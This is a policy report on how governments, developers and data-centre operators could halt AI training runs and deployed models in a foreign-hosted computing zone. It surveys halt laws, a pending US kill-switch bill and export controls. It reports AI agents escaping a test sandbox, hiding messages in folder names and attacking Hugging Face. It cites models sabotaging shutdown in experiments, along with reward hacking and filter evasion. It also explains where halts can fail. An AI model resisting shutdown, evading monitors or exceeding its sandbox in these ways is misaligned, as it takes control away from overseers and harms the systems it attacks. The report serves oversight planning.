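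It is much safer for the home state to make the developer halt the training than to halt it directly. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant amounted to a search in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they keep it. The reasoning is that the United States is only compelling a company at home, even if the company retrieves the data from abroad. A halt order could rest on the same reasoning, though the CLOUD Act itself covers only the preservation and disclosure of data.

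A home state's order to a company is effective only to the extent that the company controls the training run. Suppose that the zone's customer is the developer's European subsidiary, and that only engineers in Europe hold the stop credentials. The United States would have to order the parent company to instruct its subsidiary, and the halt would depend on the engineers obeying. The United States could not compel a UAE operator with no American business unless it had some other leverage, such as control over the operator's chip supply.

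### Which states have a halt power

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning an authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity for one. None of the instruments in force covers the servers on which a model runs, the processors or the power supply. A zone contains this equipment, so a foreign official would find powers in AI law over the developer's product but not over the zone's operator.

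Four of the seven measures do little more than suspend a service or withdraw permission to use it. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Two Chinese measures let regulators suspend services to the public. Korea's newer AI law lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The other three, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, at least provide for stopping a system in operation.

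Many plausible guest states have no AI-specific power to order a halt. Perez lists the United Kingdom, Canada, India, Switzerland and Singapore among the countries without a binding AI statute in July 2026. A British zone in Saudi Arabia would therefore gain no such power from British law. The survey does not cover the UAE, the operator's home state in the first example. It also leaves out general emergency, police and export laws, so it understates what a determined government could do.

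### The EU, Korea and Vietnam

Under Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The guest state could not use this power. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive authority over the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority could only ask the Commission to act. The Commission could make the developer stop offering Europeans the earlier model in the imagined zone. But the same copies could keep running on the same machines for users in Saudi Arabia or Brazil, because a developer can withdraw a model from the European market without switching it off.

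The Commission could not use the AI Act to halt the training run, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. It might well know about the run, though, since a developer must notify it on learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. Rauer's suggestion of making the AI Act the law of the zone would not help, because the exclusion would apply there too. A European guest state that wanted the power to halt training would have to write it into its own law or the hosting agreement.

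Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. The overseer works for the organisation using the system, and no public authority may trigger the stop.

Article 60(3) of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to anyone who develops the technology, uses it or provides a service with it, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The article does not require a product to be on the market. A Korean ministry could therefore plausibly order a Korean company to stop a training run in Saudi Arabia, which neither the Commission nor, probably, Vietnam could do.

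A Korean government that ordered a halt might find no shutdown function to activate, because the science minister may only recommend that developers build one in. Perez doubts that a power spread across all of central government, with no office to run it, could handle a real emergency. The trigger would cover an attack on a hospital network but not the theft of model weights. If Korea were only the guest state, an American developer with no business there would have little to lose by refusing to comply.

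Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since March 2026. After a serious incident in an AI system, Article 12 requires developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall the system. State agencies may also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. But a model in training is hard to describe as a system that anyone could recall. If a model broke into outside computers during training, an official could argue that it had caused a serious incident, and might persuade a Vietnamese developer, but could not use Article 12 before the incident happened.

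### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

The United States, the developer's most likely home state, has no AI statute that authorizes halting a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither lets the official who receives the report stop anything. A pending House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, order a company to shut down an AI system.

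A covered system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. A covered company must operate such a system, offer it to third parties and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would update both definitions by rule, first within 90 days of enactment and then annually. The definitions do not require the company to be American or its computers to be in the United States.

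Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the system's inference, which is the running of a finished model to produce outputs
- terminate users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system or reducing its computing power, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

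An emergency order requires a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds. The first is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The second is sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. The third is a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions.

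The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determine that an incident "has occurred" and order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would verify compliance through audits, telemetry, forensic work or on-site inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

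A company that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Renting the imagined zone's 250,000 accelerators at an assumed $2 an hour each costs $12 million a day, so the maximum penalty would more than double the cost of continuing to train. However, the Secretary could impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing. The bill also allows the Attorney General to seek a court injunction, which would put more pressure on the company's executives in an emergency.

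### The bill applied to the imagined zone

The bill would work reasonably well for the earlier model that serves users from the zone. If that model evaded its monitoring and began to act on its own goals, the Secretary could order the developer to stop every copy, including those in data centres outside Saudi Arabia, because the order would go to the company rather than a particular site. The host state could stop only the copies on its territory.

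The bill is much less certain to cover the training run. Its list of measures does not mention training, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 expressly covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, and nobody outside the company can use the new model yet. The model also earned nothing last year. A developer resisting a halt could also argue that the bill applies to a system "developed" with $100 million of computing, not one still in development.

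Government lawyers could fairly reply that the developer already qualifies as a covered company through its earlier model, and that the bill's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" could include the successor. At $2 an hour per accelerator, the run would pass $100 million after 200 hours, or a little over eight days. And an order "may include" the listed measures, so the Secretary could arguably require others. A judge might accept all this, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency. Adding a few words about training to the definition of a shutdown would remove most of the doubt.

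The scope of the bill's testing exclusion is also unclear, even for the incident that prompted the bill. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such an incident, since it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is outside any test, wherever it started. That seems the better view, but the text is not explicit. The bill also does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could try to argue that the exclusion covers reinforcement learning because it uses scored tasks.

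The bill handles two of the emergencies in the imagined zone poorly. Human thieves copying the weights would not be a covered incident, because the bill covers only a system that gains access to its own weights. If a user were directing the deployed model against hospitals, the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. As Perez points out, the Secretary can act only after an incident is complete, not when harm is imminent, and the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. In the first hour of an attack on hospitals, a written request to suspend the user's account would probably be more useful than the emergency power.

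Verification would also have to be done mostly from a distance. The bill allows investigations outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law". American inspectors would need consent from Saudi Arabia, and perhaps from the guest state, to enter the zone. Without consent, they could read the developer's logs in America, but they might not be able to tell from them whether someone had restarted a saved checkpoint on machines outside the developer's control.

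### The argument over the bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers then, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. She adds that the Senate blocked another shutdown bill, by Republican John Kennedy, in September.

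Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues against a kill-switch law in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and that officials are more likely to misuse it. He adds that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. He also objects on free-speech grounds to a government switch over any information system, and warns that American law "does not govern Chinese systems or global systems", so the burden would fall on American developers. Giella reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would rather require monitoring, since AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being shut down.

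The sponsors reply that AI now takes actions rather than just answering questions. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model, and Moran argues that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, adds that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

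Thierer is right about speed, because two consultations and a formal determination could easily take longer than an hour. His point about foreign systems is weaker for a zone, because American law governs an American developer in Saudi Arabia, and an order would take effect at the company's office. The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss, but rejecting the bill would not remove it. The government had taken a model offline without any such law six weeks before Lieu introduced the bill.

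### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials on the evening of 11 June that it had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's role was hard to explain because it is a major investor in Anthropic, and it declined to discuss the details.

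Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The accounts could both be true, and in both Anthropic kept the models running when officials first asked it to stop.

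The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The order did not require a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

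The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog later identified its legal basis as Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Lawfare explains that such a letter binds the company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. According to Just Security, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

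The order's legality is uncertain. Export rules cover the release of controlled technology to foreigners, and someone who gets an answer from a model does not obviously receive any technology. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this as unsettled, while Lawfare found the likely legal framework "at least facially plausible". Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it, so the models went offline without a court having to decide whether it was lawful.

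Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. The letter gave no details of the danger, and the company believed the concern was a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without any special technique. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the research.

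Officials thought Anthropic would not take them seriously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Under Secretary Kessler, Commerce's head of export controls, later defended the letter before Congress. S&P Global reports that he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a telephone call. He added that another part of the department was responsible for the assessment. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could rely only on Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of the technique.

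Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

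For the imagined zone, the episode is good evidence that a home state can stop a deployed model quickly and everywhere. The withdrawal came less than five hours after the letter and about a day after Amazon's warning. Anthropic itself was the chokepoint because it could cut off access to both models, which counts against the argument in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The same method would not work on a model whose weights anyone could download.

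The letter is weaker evidence about training, because it restricted who could use two finished models and did not tell Anthropic to stop computing. A similar letter about the new model in the zone would cause serious trouble, since the operator's staff are foreigners and the weights are on Saudi soil. But the developer might comply by locking out the foreign staff and letting Americans run the job remotely. To stop the run, Commerce would probably have to treat keeping the weights in Saudi Arabia as an export that needs a licence. Commerce issued a rule in January 2025 that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but abandoned it that May, just before companies had to comply.

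To stop the computing itself, a president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the president may forbid Americans to use property in which a foreigner has an interest. The operator's accelerators are such property, so an order could forbid the developer to use them. The developer might challenge the order in court, and a judge might suspend it, but most companies would stop the computing before going to court.

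### Chip export licences for the Gulf

The June letter gave Washington leverage over the developer, and a chip licence could extend that leverage to the operator, whether Saudi or Emirati, because the zone would probably use American-designed accelerators. Since 2023, exporters have needed a Commerce licence to send the most advanced of these to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. In November 2025, Commerce approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of Humain and G42, on condition that both companies met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allotment is about a seventh of the number of chips in the imagined zone. Commerce normally keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether these require the companies to stop computing on request.

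The US Commerce Department could require a halt mechanism as a condition of an export licence. The export regulations allow it to set such conditions, and to revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A condition might require the operator to disconnect a named customer within an hour of a call from the department. This would give the US government more direct control over the machines than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. Saudi Arabia would have reason to dislike it, since an American official could then stop computing on Saudi soil without asking the Saudi government or the guest state.

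Without such a condition, revoking a licence would not stop chips that are already running. Perez notes that export controls govern the acquisition of processors, not their operation. Revocation would block the next delivery and perhaps repairs and technical support, so the zone would deteriorate over months while the training run finished. The threat of revocation might work sooner, because Humain needs many more licences for its planned expansion and its managers have a strong reason to do what Commerce asks, even when the request has no legal force.

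The recent American measures described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mainly concern Chinese access to restricted chips. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has said that it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. An American developer in an approved Saudi zone could pass both checks while its training run was out of control. However, the rule extends the government's attention from chip sales to computing rentals, which a halt condition for the Gulf would also have to cover.

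## How the operator stops a training run or a deployed model

In the imagined zone, a halt has to be carried out by a handful of engineers from two companies, whoever orders it. Either company can interrupt the run alone, but they usually have to act together to keep it stopped. The US developer's staff can cancel the training job from California and know where every checkpoint is. The operator's on-site staff can switch off the machines but may be unable to read the data stored on them.

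### Who controls each layer

The developer controls the training program, the model's weights and the accounts its staff use to start jobs. The operator controls the machines and the network connecting them. It often runs the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, so it can take machines away from a job without knowing the developer's passwords. The building may belong to a third company, which controls the cooling, the doors and the electrical switches. That company can shut down a whole hall but cannot stop a single job inside it. The chip maker has the least control at present. It supplies repairs and also updates the firmware, the low-level software inside a chip, but Nvidia said publicly in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

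Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent, which is a model connected to a program that lets it use tools and outside services. The table applies that list to the imagined zone.

| Site | Who controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and outside services | Developer, or the customer who set up the agent | The model itself, and any other tool or route still open |
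| The server running the agent's program | Customer, or the customer's cloud company | The model; the program can also start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Operator and developer | The agent's program, with requests to tools already sent |
| The accelerators | Operator; the chip maker too, if chips needed its authorisation | Copies of the model on other chips, and all saved weights |
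| The power supply | Building owner and electricity company | Copies elsewhere and effects outside the zone; the cut may also damage logs |

The last three sites are enough for the main part of a training run, in which the model only processes stored data. All six matter in reinforcement learning, because the model also uses tools. Perez adds a seventh site, which came to light when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It was a shared store of software components that the agents used to exchange messages, although they were supposed only to read it.

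No step in a halt should depend on the model's cooperation. In experiments described by Perez, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. These situations were contrived, but resistance was still about 16% on a benchmark built from more realistic ones, which is far too high for an emergency control. However, a model can act only through ordinary software that carries out its requests, and an engineer can stop that software by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

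The software that performs the stop can itself be attacked. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut down the plant. The agents in the July incident gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An administrator of such a cluster can normally start and cancel jobs, and a halt depends on that power. The zone's stop controls therefore belong on a separate network, with accounts that neither the model nor the training job can reach.

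### Stopping the training run

Engineers should disable automatic restart before they cancel the job, because training software treats a sudden stop as a fault and tries to recover from it. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 466 interruptions over 54 days of training the largest model on up to about 16,000 accelerators, or roughly one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned only 47 of them, and most of the others came from faulty hardware. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because automated systems handled the rest. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 250,000 accelerators would be interrupted about every eleven minutes and would be impossible without automatic recovery. A halt that kills the processes but leaves this software on might last only a few minutes.

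If the operator only kills the job, it may start again. The scheduler can put a failed job back in its queue, a separate watchdog program may relaunch it, and spare machines may be ready to take over. Some of the recovery scripts may run on the developer's computers in the United States, where the operator cannot see them. An operator acting alone should therefore withdraw the machines from the developer's account altogether.

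The scheduler then cancels the run. It sends every process a signal to finish, waits, and kills whatever is left. The default wait is thirty seconds in Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers. The training software can save a last checkpoint in that time if the developer has set it up to do so and the storage is fast enough.

Whether the operator should save a new checkpoint before stopping a training run depends on the emergency. If the alarm turns out to be false, the checkpoint saves the developer money. If the model is out of control, saving a checkpoint creates another copy of an untrusted model, so the engineers may prefer to kill the job at once and lock the earlier checkpoints. They should still keep at least one copy under guard, since investigators will need it.

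The latest checkpoint may also be the wrong place to resume. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the July attack came partly from a training run in which attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over time, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Restarting such a run from its last checkpoint would probably bring the problem back, so the developer would need a checkpoint from before the behaviour began. Perez reports that Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it rolled back the training of Mythos Preview after discovering reward hacking, in which the model earned training rewards in ways the developer had not intended.

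Once the job has stopped, the developer should revoke every credential that could start another one or open a checkpoint. These include staff passwords, credentials that programs use, and any credentials the model might have seen. The developer has to keep one emergency account active, or the engineers may lock themselves out halfway through.

To secure the weights, the operator lists every copy, including backups abroad, moves the decryption keys offline and closes the outgoing links. If someone is stealing the weights, the operator closes the links first. A thief who only wants to use the model needs only the weights, which for the trillion-weight model would take 27 minutes to copy at ten gigabits per second. A full checkpoint also holds the running values that the training method needs, so it might be about 14 terabytes and take around three hours to copy at the same speed.

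Before anyone rebuilds a machine, the operator has to send the logs to storage that neither the model nor the job can alter. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store that its agents had been misusing. The rebuild also wiped the agents' messages before the people in charge of the response had understood them.

The last step is to confirm that the accelerators are idle. The developer's software will report this, but the operator can check it independently against the electricity meters and the traffic between machines. A run that fills most of the zone draws hundreds of megawatts, so the meters will clearly show when it stops. But a copy of a finished model running on sixteen accelerators would draw only about 32 kilowatts, less than 0.01% of the zone's supply, which is too little to stand out on a meter. To find that copy, the operator would have to account for each machine separately.

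The operator should telephone the grid operator about the drop in power demand. Meta reported that a site's demand could change by tens of megawatts within moments when all its accelerators started or stopped together, and the imagined zone is many times larger. If the emergency allows a few minutes' delay, the operator can stop the machines hall by hall.

### The price of stopping

At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, the zone's 250,000 accelerators cost $750,000 an hour. If the run saves a checkpoint every half hour, an abrupt stop destroys at most $375,000 of work, and about half that on average. The actual loss should be lower still, because a run of this size would probably save more often and some of the accelerators are serving the earlier model.

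Sitting idle costs about $18 million a day. That figure uses a round rate of $3, and the $2 assumed earlier for the AI Kill Switch Act would cut it by a third. At either rate, waiting for permission to resume costs much more than the stop itself. At $3, a false alarm cleared up in an hour costs around $1 million, while a two-week investigation costs $252 million. Going back to a week-old checkpoint would add another $126 million.

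If the order covers only the training run, not the whole site, the operator can recover some of the cost by renting the idle machines to other customers. A developer that has reserved the machines for a year will probably owe the rent whether or not it uses them. The operator would then lose little by obeying, and the developer would have more reason to contest the order.

### Stopping a deployed model

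To halt a deployed model, the developer should first have the gateway, the program that receives users' requests, refuse requests for that model in every country. It then has to switch off automatic rerouting between sites and the feature that starts new copies when demand rises or old ones fail. Shutting down the copies in the zone is worthwhile only after these steps.

Ordinary conversations can finish within a minute or so, but agents may work for hours, and many of their programs run on customers' own servers. If the model stops answering, the program may keep trying or switch to another company's model. The developer should therefore revoke any tool access it controls and tell customers to cancel pending actions. It cannot reverse completed actions, so payments or messages already sent will go through.

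The developer can stop copies in other countries if it runs them itself. If other cloud companies serve the model under licence, each of them also has to stop its own copies, and a Saudi or European order may not bind them. The operator of the zone can't stop any of these copies and may not know they exist, so the developer needs an up-to-date list of every place where the weights are stored or running.

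If a copy is running on a machine outside that list, stopping it may be impossible. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a rogue system relatively straightforward to shut down while it is confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. Investigators might trace copies by their internet addresses, though they warn that the search could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". The operator therefore has good reason to close the outgoing links even before anyone is certain that the model is trying to leave.

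A hospital that relies on the model to triage patients needs an older model or a manual procedure ready to take over as soon as the model stops. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption. That seems right for the imagined zone, since officials will hesitate to order a halt if they expect it to close an emergency ward.

The developer should also know in advance how long a shutdown takes. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires the company's developers to describe how they would turn off a feature or return to an earlier version, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 took under five hours, some of which was probably spent deciding what to do. After the shutdown, the simplest way to check that no gateway still accepts traffic is to send test requests from several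 countries.

### What has stopped AI systems in practice

There is little evidence on emergency halts of training runs, but Perez has studied what stopped AI systems that were causing harm. Perez coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from deployed systems, and removed those in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way.

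| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |
| Total stopped | 241 |

Private decisions were the most common reason for a stop, though they accounted for less than a third of stops. The 34 cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers are the nearest parallel to an operator acting in a zone. They show that companies that developers rely on sometimes intervene, but not often.

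Perez looked at the cases where nothing had stopped the system and asked whether anything could have. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, something needed to stop the system was missing, and in 506 of those it was legal or institutional authority. But for agents and other autonomous systems, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to conclude much about whether the main problem in the zone's data centres is technical.

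The coding has other limits. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance, and by personal judgment in the hard cases. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and found that five needed correction. The rules counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which raises the share of incidents classed as legal gaps.

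The database records things that went wrong, so it will miss many systems that someone quietly switched off in time. Perez also did not count withdrawals after the harm was complete as stops. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies fail to stop dangerous systems in general. It is better evidence that the automatic kill switch, which dominates political debate, has rarely ended a reported harm.

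### How Hugging Face stopped an attack from an unknown source

Perez's data end in May 2026, two months before the incident that most resembles an emergency in a data zone. In that incident, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and mostly in isolation from one another, but they bypassed both restrictions through an internal software store called Artifactory. Some 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, according to the outside investigators Perez cites, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

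OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know what this meant. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, and OpenAI then resumed the evaluations with the same models and tasks. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board, this time hiding messages in folder names. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

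The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed them from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked credentials. The staff were able to defend their own systems without knowing which model was behind the attack.

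But the defence did not affect the agents themselves, which turned back to OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company then began to stop the evaluation runs. It linked them to the Hugging Face attack a day later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI publicly identified its models five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement by then.

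A government trying to halt the attack during that week would not have known which company to contact. The agents had also taken over a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, as a base for later attacks, so a network address in Hugging Face's records might not have led to OpenAI. In the imagined zone, a hospital in a third country might report an intrusion to the Saudi police before the developer suspected its own model. The operator could help by comparing the hospital's records with the zone's outgoing traffic, but only if it had logged that traffic.

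Hugging Face also had difficulty getting a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models its staff tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. An operator in the zone should be prepared for the same refusals, or for an order to shut down the model it relies on for analysis.

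### What the companies paused afterwards

In response to the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September account, *Path to Astra*.

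A separate pause concerned Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy commits OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. This may have been consistent with the policy, since OpenAI was adding safeguards and had not confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. An official told only that OpenAI had "paused Astra" would not have known that development was continuing.

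Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting external hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. These measures covered training and testing, not the models already serving customers. The post also disclosed the February rollback of Mythos Preview and an April freeze of some training environments. Perez points out that Anthropic had announced neither at the time. Outsiders evidently cannot tell from a company's public behaviour whether it has stopped a run.

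OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This was much closer to a general halt, and it covered some use of finished models as well as training. It did not cover less capable models or, apparently, answers that a model gives without using tools. The wording also leaves it unclear whether training without tools had to stop. A Saudi operator that received the same words in an order from a foreign ministry could not settle that question internally, as OpenAI could.

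All these pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided their scope and length. They are good evidence that a developer can interrupt frontier training for weeks and survive the cost, but weaker evidence about an emergency in a zone, where another company runs the machines and the developer may disagree with the order.

### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a developer to have the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. Perez explains that this meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

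Under this definition, a developer could not have kept using that morning's checkpoint internally, because the checkpoint would have counted as the model or a derivative. The duty applied only to what the developer controlled, so it would not have covered a stolen copy. It also did not cover the outside tools and services through which a deployed agent acts.

The bill placed a similar duty on companies operating large computing clusters. If a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down that customer's resources. Such a duty would suit the imagined zone well, since the operator could act when the developer was unwilling or unreachable. California could hardly have enforced it in Riyadh, but a hosting agreement or rental contract could impose the same duty.

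### Processors that need permission to run

Another proposal would build the halt into the accelerators. Each chip would run only while it held a valid authorisation, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Perez cites a 2024 design by Aarne, Fist and Withers in which a security module on the chip checks for a renewed licence key, and later work by Petrie and Aarne that would put the check in firmware. This reverses the usual default, because the chips stop unless someone authorises them to continue. It could work even if the operator refused to cooperate or the model had taken over the operator's network, provided neither could forge the authorisation.

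In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest readiness grade, which they reserve for ideas without a working prototype. They gave data-centre controls their highest grade. The zone's first accelerators will therefore probably arrive without built-in controls, and a separate switch in the building is the more realistic choice for now.

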